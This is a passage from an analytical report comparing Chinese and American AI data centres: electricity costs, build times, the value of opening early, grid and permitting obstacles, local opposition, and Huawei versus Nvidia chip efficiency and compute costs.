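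That is more than the 0.80 yuan implied for eastern China. At 0.80 yuan, the saving would be 4.0 to 4.2 billion yuan. The consumption figure of 8.8 billion kWh is also high, since it assumes a constant load of one gigawatt all year. At 0.80 yuan and Epoch AI's 7.09 billion kWh, the saving falls to between 3.2 and 3.4 billion yuan. Only He's figure of 25 cents for Beijing would comfortably support the full saving of 5 billion yuan, and that figure is doubtful.

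So the manager's number is probably too high, though not absurd for a comparison with China's most expensive cities. It would make no sense as a comparison with the United States, because the claimed saving of $741 million is more than the entire $590 million electricity bill of Epoch AI's American site.

### Is cheap power decisive?

Several prominent people think China could win the AI race because of its electricity. Mint reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, predicted in late 2025 that China would win because of its power advantage. Barchart's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Warns 'China Has Twice the Amount of Energy'* reports that he said at another event that it made no sense for China to have twice as much energy as the United States but a smaller economy. Strategists at the investment bank Jefferies told Gordon that China was the likely "big winner", partly because its energy was cheap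 and practically unlimited. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, called electricity "our competitive advantage" in March 2026, according to Magzter.

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimates that an Nvidia H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. If the price of power doubled, that would rise to $1.50. He thinks AI companies would hardly care, because the value of what they can do with the chip is growing much faster.

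His ten cents is close to the figure calculated from other sources. Newkirk and colleagues model a 100,000-GPU site that draws an average of 0.91 kilowatts per H100. At Epoch AI's PUE and electricity price, powering each H100 costs just under 9 cents an hour. Moving the chip to Ulanqab would save a little over 3 cents an hour.

Cheap electricity gives China a very small cost advantage per unit of AI output, which weakens the common argument that small savings add up when a company sells huge quantities. An expert quoted in Caixin Global's *Expert Calls for Electricity-Computing Integration to Build China’s AI Edge* (2026) argues that China's green-power hubs have a cost advantage, and estimates that generating a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) takes 0.1 to 0.3 kWh. Even at 0.3 kWh, paying 5.2 cents per kWh instead of 8.34 saves less than one cent per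 million tokens. Global Times presents cheap electricity as one reason why Chinese models can be several times cheaper than American ones, but a saving of that size could explain such a gap only for models that sell for a cent or two per million tokens.

Patel is therefore right about price. But Huang and Jefferies also worry about whether American companies can get enough electricity at all. A shortage could stop a data centre from running even though electricity makes up only 7% of its cost.

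### How much power each country has to spare

China generated 10.6 trillion kWh of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). It plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030. Two-thirds of that is due to come from renewable sources, which produce much less over a year than they would at full capacity, so the 1,500 GW figure somewhat overstates China's advantage.

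China's electricity consumption grows each year by about as much as that of American data centres is expected to grow from 2024 to 2030. Zhao and colleagues report that China uses over 10 trillion kWh a year and that this rises by about 5%, or 500 billion kWh, annually. American data centres used 192 billion kWh in 2024 and may use 649 billion in 2030, according to the US government figures that Global Times cites.

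Goldman Sachs predicts that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity in 2030, which Gordon describes as three times what the world's data centres will need. The multiple depends heavily on the demand forecast. Mint reports that researchers at RAND, an American think-tank, think AI data centres worldwide could need 327 GW by then, which would reduce the multiple to 1.2. Either way, the spare capacity is far more than China is likely to use for AI soon. Mint also quotes a UBS analyst who expects the country to build another 25 GW of AI data centres by 2029, and names the shortage of advanced chips as a big reason why China isn't yet using its surplus.

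A national surplus of power doesn't guarantee power at a particular site. Data centres already account for 26% of the load on the local grid in Datong, a northern coal city, according to Zhao and colleagues. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) reports that high electricity costs and limits on energy use will hold back data centres around Shanghai, and that grid works in some areas take longer to build than the data centres. The government can ease these constraints by steering projects west, although customers who need very fast responses may still want computers nearby.

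The United States has less spare generating capacity than China, but it isn't short of electricity all year round. Patel points out that utilities build enough capacity for the hottest days, so much of it sits idle at other times. He estimates that batteries and plants that run only at peak times could free up about 20% of the grid, or 200 GW, for data centres, though he concedes that the necessary regulatory changes are difficult. That would be ample for several years of construction, so the main American problem is connecting new sites and covering a few peak hours.

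### Generating power on site

American developers who can't get a timely grid connection are increasingly building their own power plants. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" generation because the power never passes through the utility's meter. Most of the plants burn natural gas in turbines or piston engines, and some use fuel cells.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, found in June that the grid still served most American data-centre load, but they expect on-site plants to power more than half of each year's new capacity by 2028. By September, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, were tracking 75 GW of firm orders in the supply chain. Very little of this is running yet. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* estimates that about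 3 GW will be operating by the end of 2026. In Virginia, Vantage Data Centers has run a site on eight gas turbines since September 2025, after the local utility told it that a grid connection would take many years.

On-site power almost always costs more than grid power, according to Patel. He puts the price of the most efficient type of gas plant, which isn't well suited to this use, at $1,500 per kilowatt, and that of alternatives at up to $3,500. Epoch AI's 1 GW site would need up to 1,140 MW including cooling, or about 1,370 MW with 20% in reserve. At $3,500 per kilowatt, the plant would cost $4.8 billion, or $0.62 billion a year over its life using the same recovery factor as for the building (0.13). If fuel and maintenance cost 4 cents per kWh, an illustrative figure, they would bring the annual total to $0.90 billion, compared with $0.59 billion for grid power.

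The more expensive on-site plant therefore adds about $0.3 billion a year, which is just under 4% of the site's total cost, or about 5 cents on Patel's $1.40 chip-hour. At $1,500 per kilowatt, on-site power would cost roughly the same as grid power. With the more expensive plant, China's saving on electricity would grow from $0.22 billion to about $0.54 billion a year, or 6% of the American total. Developers pay the premium because they would otherwise leave far more expensive chips waiting for a grid connection.

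## How fast can each country build, and what is a year worth?

Chinese developers probably finish a typical AI data centre about six months sooner than American developers, although the fastest American sites are built as quickly as the fastest Chinese ones. For a 100 MW site full of Nvidia chips, opening six months earlier is worth roughly $300 million to $350 million. A Chinese owner gains this value only if the chips arrive by the time the building is ready.

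### When the clock starts and stops

Olcott and Wu report that many data centres in Ulanqab should take 12 to 18 months to build, against 18 to 24 in the United States, a difference of six months between midpoints. According to Caixin Global, Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud gives 6 to 12 months for China and 12 to 24 for the United States, a difference of nine months. Neither account gives the starting point for these build times. Wang was also promoting his company's modular design, which Chen reports can cut the time to 100 days. That figure probably covers assembling the modules on a prepared site with power nearby.

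Nvidia's Jensen Huang gives a much longer estimate for the United States, three years from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*). His estimate is closer to the others than it looks because it measures to a later point. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site takes 24 months from project approval to its first running chips and another 12 to reach its full 100 MW, or three years in total.

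They also start counting only at "approval", when the developer already has the main permits and knows where the power will come from, so they leave out the months spent finding a site and getting permission.

| Estimate or site | China, months | United States, months | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olcott and Wu | 12–18 | 18–24 | Not stated | Completion |
| Wang, from Caixin Global | 6–12 | 12–24 | Not stated | Completion |
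| Huang, from Paoli | – | About 36 | Breaking ground | Working supercomputer |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | – | 24 | Project approval | First chips running |
| Stargate Abilene | – | 13 | Announcement or land clearing | First phase running, 147 MW |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 15 | – | Land clearing | First building running, 38 MW |

The last two rows are based on satellite images, permits and company statements collected by Epoch AI, and they don't show a Chinese lead. OpenAI's Abilene campus in Texas had its first 147 MW running after 13 months. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* reports that the data-centre company VNET began clearing land in Ulanqab on 25 March 2024 and had one 38 MW building running by July 2025. The site didn't pass 147 MW until November, after 19 months.

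Abilene also grew faster afterwards. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, by September 2026, and that the last two probably came online around 1 November. Abilene received its first chips in June 2025, and the whole campus took roughly two and a half years. At a similar age, VNET's site had 221 MW. VNET's first five buildings took about a year each from clearing to operation, but the next four are on course to take two. VNET may have slowed down because it lacked chips or customers, rather than because its builders couldn't work faster.

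These dates are approximate because Epoch AI usually can't see when chips start running. At American sites, it assumes fitting-out takes 150 days after the roof is finished, unless it has better evidence. It assumed three months for VNET. With the American assumption, the first VNET building would have taken about 17 months.

Abilene isn't typical either. It used gas turbines for part of its first phase, and sites with their own power start operating sooner. In Epoch AI's records, American sites that rely mainly on their own power averaged 13 months to first operation, while those that rely on the grid averaged 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these to 18 and 30 months for future projects, because queues are growing and the database may over-represent unusually fast sites. Their 24-month estimate is the average of those two figures.

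China has fast sites too, such as Galaxy, where the first 120 MW was ready within a year. A six-month national lead is therefore plausible for ordinary projects, but the estimates behind it are rounded and unclearly defined, and a few sites with known dates can't confirm it.

### How Carnegie's model values a delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a June 2026 financial model for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think-tank. It estimates what a new 100 MW data centre would be worth to a hyperscaler in ten countries, including the United States, the United Arab Emirates, India and Germany, but not China.

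The model combines purchase costs, running costs, taxes, building times and expected revenue over a twelve-year life. The site uses Nvidia GB200 chips and replaces them every four years. The owner rents out each chip for $10 an hour at first and for less as it ages, and keeps an average of 70% of the chips in use. After twelve years, the model adds a resale value of eight times average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It then discounts everything to present value at 6% a year. Each country's result is the average of two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it burns gas for power until it is connected.

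An American site is worth about $10 billion. Opening a year late lowers that value by $543 million, or about 5.5%. Few other changes lower it as much.

| Change to the American site | Loss of value, $ million |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | 172 |

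Delay also changes the ranking of countries. The United States ranks second, behind the United Arab Emirates, but another year of delay would drop it to fifth.

Delay matters so much because revenue is far larger than any running cost. A full 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month when its chips are new. Electricity for a year at constant full load costs about $66 million at the model's grid price of 7.5 cents per kWh, so one month of early revenue would pay for about three years of power.

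The owner doesn't lose a whole year's revenue, though. The model moves the project back, including the chip purchases, and the same money arrives later. At a 6% discount rate, waiting a year for something worth $10 billion costs

$$\$10 \text{ billion} \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.06}\right) \approx \$0.57 \text{ billion}$$

which is close to the model's own figure. Nearly all of the loss is therefore the cost of waiting for the site's profits. If the owner has already bought the chips, the damage is much greater, because they age in storage. On Epoch AI's cost figures, hardware for 100 MW of IT power costs about $600 million a year, so six idle months would waste $300 million.

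The model's conclusion depends heavily on rental prices. A less profitable site loses less by opening late, but its electricity bill stays the same. If the site's value were about a fifth lower, a year's delay would cost no more than a doubling of electricity prices. A 5% change in revenue moves the value by about 8.5%, so revenue would need to be only 11 to 13% lower. That drop is well within the uncertainty, because the model's rental price of $10 is only slightly below the cheapest on-demand price in May 2026, $10.50, and large customers with long contracts usually pay less.

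### What a six-month Chinese lead would be worth

On the American figures, opening six months earlier is worth $353 million. This estimate is probably a little high, because the model discounts in whole-year steps, which makes results for shorter delays uneven. Continuous discounting at 6% gives $287 million.

Chinese electricity at 5.2 cents instead of 7.5 would add about $135 million in the same model, so China's lead is worth more than twice as much as its cheaper power. The lead is worth less than China's cheaper construction, which would save about $540 million before tax on a 100 MW site at the central estimates of $6.6 million per MW in China and $12 million in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that construction costs have a small effect compared with delay, but China's construction discount is large and its lead is only about half a year.

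All this assumes that the Chinese site earns as much per MW as an American one. A site with less capable chips would probably earn less, and the value of opening early would shrink in proportion.

Late chips are a bigger problem for the calculation. A data centre can start earning only when the building is ready and the chips have arrived. Suppose a Chinese building is ready after 15 months and an American one after 21. If the Chinese owner's chips also take 21 months, the lead is worth nothing, and the owner loses about $20 million by leaving a finished $660 million building idle for six months, at 6% a year. If the chips come after 18 months, the lead shrinks to three months. Világgazdaság names chips as the one serious obstacle left for Chinese developers, and some finished Chinese sites are already standing empty.

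### What slows American projects

For most American developers, the biggest obstacle is connecting to the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list waits of one to three years nationally and up to seven in northern Virginia. Much of the queue consists of projects that will never be built. In August 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of them came from data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that when ERCOT sorted its list in September, it excluded 302 GW of projects from its first group study and put only 66 GW in the top tier.

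Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to shorten the queue. Applicants must prove that they control a site, disclose duplicate requests, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept disconnection in an emergency. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new data-centre connections until regulators had audited them. ERCOT postponed its study and stopped approving power for sites of 75 MW or more. By 28 November it had not publicly said it would resume, and its audit reports are due on 10 December. Sites with their own generators are exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. This exemption gives developers another reason to build gas plants.

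The federal government has been trying to speed up grid connections. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, to consider rules for any new user above 20 MW. FERC took its first big step that December, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). It ordered PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to offer three new kinds of service to data centres beside power plants if they were willing to limit what they draw from the grid.

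In June 2026 FERC told the regional operators it oversees to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation*, 2026). This was less than the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). PJM proposed to cut the supply of large users that don't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of this plan in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). A year after the Energy Department's request, important parts of the rules are still unsettled.

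Permits are usually a smaller problem than power, because developers can apply at several sites at once. But a state can stop issuing them with little warning. On 21 September Governor Abbott told the Texas environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits, and the agency did not resume normal reviews until 16 November. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. She takes office in January.

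Equipment is also slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive, up from one year before the pandemic, and large gas turbines take two to three years or more. GE Vernova has sold all the turbines it can make through 2028. Developers have turned to smaller turbines and factory-built modules, which also reduce the work left for scarce electricians. Some, such as Crusoe, have also raised electricians' pay, but that mostly moves electricians between sites until more people train for the job.

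American developers are building data centres faster once they break ground. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) examined satellite images of 138 projects due in 2025 and found that the median building time had fallen by five months. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but its sample covers 82% of the capacity the country added that year. In the fastest project, Meta put chips in large tents while the permanent walls were still curing. Getting a project started is harder than building it. Developers had announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, but SynMax expected only about 200 to open that year.

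### Local opposition and moratoriums

Many American projects now fail because the neighbours don't want them. They worry about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution from gas plants. In an August 2026 poll, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, while a year earlier opinion was roughly evenly split.

The research group Data Center Watch counts data-centre projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Those projects were worth about $156 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the figures for the second quarter as 45 projects and $68 billion.

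Outright cancellations then rose sharply. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites the news site Heatmap, which counted at least $260 billion of cancelled investment by the end of September, half of it in the third quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives only $64 billion for the same quarter. No total is very reliable, because about 40% of projects never disclose a budget, but both counts show a steep increase.

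Governments have responded with moratoriums. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide ones in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing a ban. New York began a year-long halt on new hyperscale sites in July. Loudoun County in northern Virginia, one of the world's densest data-centre districts, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Some places now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

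Companies have mainly responded with money. Many offer to offset residents' higher bills, and Virginia now makes hyperscalers pay for transmission lines built solely for them. The utility Entergy expects Meta's payments for power in Louisiana to save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Judging by the polls, such offers haven't persuaded many people.

Average building times leave out cancelled projects, even though a developer who loses a site after a year of planning has lost that year. The American figures therefore probably understate how long it takes to get a data centre from first plan to first chip, and the understatement is growing.

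### Why China can go faster

Chinese officials plan power supply and data centres together. The country's latest five-year plan treats computing as a new source of electricity demand, to be matched with wind and solar power in the west (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). *Mapping China's inland data centers*, by sinocities, describes how local governments and state power companies then build substations and power plants for whole data-centre districts. Ulanqab also benefits from western Inner Mongolia's own grid, which is separate from the national one and which Olcott and Wu describe as unusually flexible.

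Developers can also draw on domestic equipment makers and a large construction workforce. CBS News reports that workers have come to Ulanqab from all over China.

Tang Dajie, a researcher at the China Enterprise Institute, says that many Chinese data-centre projects begin as proposals from local governments, whereas technology companies drive the American boom under close government supervision. Znews' *Trung Quốc ráo riết xây trung tâm dữ liệu AI*, which quotes him, gives the example of Shatian, a coastal town that plans to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) turning an island into a computing park. Officials with performance targets approve projects quickly, but they also have a reason to approve unnecessary ones.

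Residents have no effective public way to stop any of this. The government controls the media and rarely tolerates protest, and The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* notes that it is especially strict about dissent over central policy. Henry Wang, who runs a Beijing think-tank, told CBS News that opposition to data centres is unheard of in China. Some public support is probably real. A UN survey found that as many as 80% of people there favour building data centres, and villagers in Guizhou told reporters about new roads and nearby jobs. But people who can't safely complain may not tell a pollster or a foreign reporter what they think, so the level of opposition is unknown. Water is already scarce around Ulanqab, and an industry official warned Olcott and Wu that it could become a problem as data centres multiply. An American developer would have to answer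 that objection at a public hearing before starting work.

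## Does cheaper construction make up for less efficient chips?

If both countries used the same chips, a Chinese AI data centre would cost about 12% less per year than an American one. But with Huawei's chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's, a unit of compute from a new Chinese site costs between 1.7 and 4.3 times as much as one from an American site, depending on the task. This estimate uses the prices Huawei was quoting in September 2026. Huawei's supply is also limited, and its whole output for 2026 would fill roughly 2 GW of data centres.

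### A formula for the trade-off

Suppose first that an American and a Chinese data centre contain identical chips bought at the same price. If non-chip costs make up a share *s* of the American total and are lower in China by a fraction *d*, the Chinese data centre's total cost is lower by a fraction *s* × *d*. For example, if *s* = 0.27 and *d* = 0.4, it costs about 11% less.

In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW American site, non-chip costs are $2.5 billion out of $8.5 billion a year, so their share of the total, *s*, is about 0.30. China saves $0.72 billion on construction (at a 45% discount), $0.22 billion on electricity and $0.05 billion on pay, or about $1.0 billion altogether. The discount on non-chip costs, *d*, is therefore 0.40, and the total saving is 12%. Construction discounts of 35 to 55% give total savings of 10 to 14%.

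Now suppose that Chinese chips need *k* times as much power for each unit of compute. The Chinese owner then needs *k* times as many transformers, cooling units and kilowatt-hours to do the same work. If the hardware for that work costs *h* times the American price, the cost of Chinese compute relative to American compute is

$$C = (1-s)\,h + s\,(1-d)\,k$$

When hardware costs the same per unit of compute (*h* = 1), China is cheaper only if *k* is below 1/(1 − *d*). With *d* = 0.40, the break-even value is about 1.7, and it stays between 1.5 and 1.9 across the range of construction discounts. A Chinese chip that needs twice the power (*k* = 2) therefore cancels the whole advantage in buildings and electricity.

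The formula also gives the break-even price for a less efficient chip. At *k* = 1, the two sites would cost the same if Chinese hardware cost 17% more per unit of compute. At *k* = 4, Chinese hardware would have to cost 60% less. Above about *k* = 5.6, the Chinese site would cost more even if its chips were free. The formula slightly overstates the penalty for inefficiency because staff and land costs don't grow in exact proportion to power, but these costs are small.

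### ChinaTalk's three sites

ChinaTalk published the best-known attempt at this comparison around the start of 2026. It covers three hypothetical 400 MW sites, one American and two Chinese, each running for three years. After cooling, ordinary processors and storage, each site has 312 MW left for AI systems. The American site uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which cost $2.6 million and draw 145 kW each. One Chinese site uses Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked Ascend 910C chips that costs $8 million and draws about 600 kW. The other uses Nvidia's older H200 chips, in eight-chip servers that cost $450,000 each.

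ChinaTalk measures output in petaFLOP/s, or thousands of trillions of calculations per second. The totals and the last row below follow from its figures, with small rounding differences.

| | GB200, United States | CloudMatrix 384, China | H200, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems installed | 2,154 | 520 | 29,523 |
| Hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
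| Electricity and staff, three years | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $6.9 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Output, petaFLOP/s | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Cost per petaFLOP/s | $42,000 | $54,000 | $73,000 |

All three sites have the same power, so *k* is the American site's output divided by the Chinese site's, which is 1.9 for the CloudMatrix. In ChinaTalk's figures, non-hardware costs are 42% lower in China, which puts the break-even *k* at 1.7. The CloudMatrix site is slightly above that, and its hardware also costs 44% more per unit of compute than the American site's. In total, its compute costs 30% more.

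In ChinaTalk's figures, the H200 site produces nearly as much compute as the American one, but each petaFLOP/s costs about 75% more. Even at $322,500 per server, the bottom of ChinaTalk's price range, the cost would be $57,000 per petaFLOP/s, more than a third above the American figure. This contradicts ChinaTalk's conclusion that access to the H200 would let China reach a similar amount of compute per dollar.

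Another reason to be careful with these results is that ChinaTalk estimates each system's speed from the rate at which it can read its memory, rather than using the chips' rated speeds. It assumes 200 calculations for every byte read, on the grounds that chips usually spend time waiting for data. This credits the GB200 with 64% of its rated speed, the CloudMatrix with 82% and the H200 with 97%, so it favours chips whose arithmetic is slow relative to their memory. At rated speeds, the cost per petaFLOP/s is about $27,000 for the GB200, $44,000 for the CloudMatrix and $71,000 for the H200, and the CloudMatrix's disadvantage against the GB200 grows from 30% to roughly 65%.

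The hardware prices also look low. A reader commented on the article that its American figures imply $26 billion per GW, while Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, usually says $40 billion to $60 billion. Epoch AI's model implies about $3.6 million per GB200 rack including networking, whereas ChinaTalk excludes networking beyond the rack. Correcting only the American price would narrow the gap with the CloudMatrix to about 8%. But the Chinese price is out of date too. At the September 2026 price of a 910C, the 384 chips would cost $6.3 million, not including servers or the thousands of optical links between them.

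Finally, ChinaTalk spreads the whole cost of the building over three years, which biases the comparison in favour of the Chinese sites. Using Epoch AI's recovery factors to spread the costs instead raises the H200 site's disadvantage from 75% to 95%.

### How much more power Huawei's chips need

Chipmakers quote several speeds for the same chip, because it can do more calculations per second when it stores each number less precisely. The common formats are BF16, FP8 and FP4, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. Comparing chips in different formats can be very misleading. Huawei's newest cabinet uses only about 9% more power per calculation in FP4 than Nvidia's GB200 does in BF16, but four times as much when both use BF16.

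That cabinet is the Atlas 950, which holds 64 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists a power draw of about 100 kilowatts and a speed of 31.1 petaFLOP/s in BF16, or about 3.2 watts per trillion calculations per second. According to Shilov's article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, the GB200 needs 0.81 watts and the CloudMatrix 1.87, or 2.3 times as much. Shilov's numbers come from SemiAnalysis, but its original article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), put the ratio at 2.6.

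A chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its memory, matters as well as its calculation speed. When a model answers a prompt, it first reads the whole prompt ("prefill") and then writes the reply one token at a time ("decode"). Prefill mostly needs arithmetic, but during decode the chip has to read the model from memory over and over, so bandwidth determines how fast it can produce the reply. Huawei does much better on bandwidth than on calculation speed.

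| System | Compared with | *k* for arithmetic | *k* for memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 | 2.3 (BF16) | 1.8 |
| Atlas 950 cabinet | GB200 | 4.0 (BF16) | 1.6 |
| Atlas 650E, air-cooled | GB200 | 5.3 (BF16) | 1.8 |
| Atlas 950 cabinet | Nvidia B300 rack | 6 (FP4) | 1.6 |
| Atlas 950 cabinet | Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | At least 7 (FP8) | At least 2.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | GB200 | 1.7 (BF16) | 1.1 |

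The power figure in the Atlas 650E row comes from Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications*, which gives a maximum of 14.5 kilowatts for eight chips. The figure for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, comes from Foxconn's estimate of 3,557 racks per gigawatt. That estimate may include power for cooling, in which case the rack itself draws less and *k* is higher. The Atlas cabinet's figure excludes the separate cabinets that hold network equipment.

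With a break-even value of 1.7, China's cheaper buildings and power just about make up for the Atlas 950's inefficiency in decoding compared with a GB200. They fall far short of doing so for arithmetic, and they fall far short on both measures when the comparison is with Vera Rubin.

Surprisingly, the newer Huawei system needs more power per BF16 calculation than the CloudMatrix. Huawei made the chip smaller. Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's chips reports that each of the 910C's two pieces of processing silicon measured about 665 square millimetres, and that Huawei cut this to about 400 for the 950DT. Huawei probably did this because the Chinese foundry SMIC gets too many defective chips when it makes large ones. The 950DT can still be the better chip for software written to use FP8 and FP4, number formats that the 910C doesn't support or handles poorly.

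Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, said that a full Huawei Atlas 950 system would deliver 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's coming NVL144, now called the Vera Rubin NVL72. The ratio is correct, since the Atlas 950 would deliver 8 exaFLOP/s in FP8 and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* lists 1.2 exaFLOP/s for the Nvidia system. But the Nvidia system is a single rack, while the Atlas 950 has 8,192 chips in 128 compute cabinets and draws about 45 times as much power.

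The Financial Times found Chinese chips 30 to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, according to Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the 'Terrible' Power Efficiency* (2025). This implies a much lower *k* of 1.4 to 2.0, which halving the electricity bill would offset. However, the H20 is a poor benchmark for an American site because Nvidia limited its speed to satisfy US export rules.

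### What Chinese compute costs at current prices

Huawei's prices have risen quickly because of a worldwide shortage of high-bandwidth memory. By September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, up 20 to 50% in two months, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The German article *Huawei-Aktie*, citing Bloomberg, converts this to about $37,300 and says it matches the price of Nvidia's B200, the chip used in GB200 racks. The B200 has twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT and about five times its BF16 speed.

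Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT before the chip had an official price. At $20,000, it found the chip matched Nvidia's $40,000 B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar and offered slightly less than a third as much FP4 compute per dollar. The higher quotes roughly halve both figures, so the 950DT falls behind the B300 on bandwidth per dollar too.

The table uses both prices to compare 1 GW sites. The American site has about 497,000 GPUs and $25 billion of hardware, or roughly $50,000 per GPU, which is $13,000 more than the chip itself costs. A Chinese site filled with Atlas 950 cabinets would hold 640,000 chips. The Chinese figures are based on the assumptions that the owner also pays $13,000 per chip for the rest of the hardware, and that non-chip costs are 40% lower.

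| 1 GW of IT power | GB200, United States | 950DT at $37,300, China | 950DT at $20,000, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, per year | $6.0 billion | $7.7 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Non-chip, per year | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total, per year | $8.5 billion | $9.2 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Yearly cost per petaFLOP/s, BF16 | $6,800 | $29,700 | $21,100 |
| Yearly cost per terabyte/s of memory bandwidth | $2,100 | $3,600 | $2,600 |

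At the current price, Chinese compute costs 4.3 times as much as American compute for arithmetic and 1.7 times as much for memory bandwidth. If buildings and electricity cost the same in both countries, the ratios would be 4.8 and 1.9. China's cheaper construction and power therefore reduce the cost of its compute by only about a tenth.

The $13,000 for supporting equipment is a guess, since a Huawei chip may need less of it than a much faster Nvidia chip. Even without that cost, the multiples are 3.4 and 1.3 at the current chip price. The $37,300 chip price is a quote reported by unnamed sources, and Huawei's largest customers may pay less. At $20,000 per chip and no other hardware cost, the Chinese site would be about 17% cheaper for memory bandwidth, but this is the only combination in which China comes out ahead, and it isn't realistic.

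A 1 GW site in the United States rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, according to figures in Patel's interview. If rents were proportional to memory bandwidth, the measure most favourable to Huawei, the Chinese site would earn $6.4 billion to $8.4 billion at American prices, less than its $9.2 billion cost. Chinese owners can stay in business because their customers have few alternatives and will pay more.

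Rated speeds probably also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform relative to Nvidia's. The 910C is rated at about 79% of the BF16 speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it performs only 60% as well as the H100. If the 950DT falls short of its rating by the same proportion, the multiple for arithmetic rises from 4.3 to 5.7.

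Much of the shortfall comes from software. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Things have improved since. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. But Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported in September that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mostly for inference.

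Huawei's networking may recover some of the loss, because its systems connect far more chips over fast links than Nvidia's racks do. Epoch AI thinks this could work well for models that split their work among many small "expert" networks, which can be spread across hundreds of chips that exchange very short messages. But Huawei hasn't published measurements of how its largest systems perform when distant chips exchange a lot of data.

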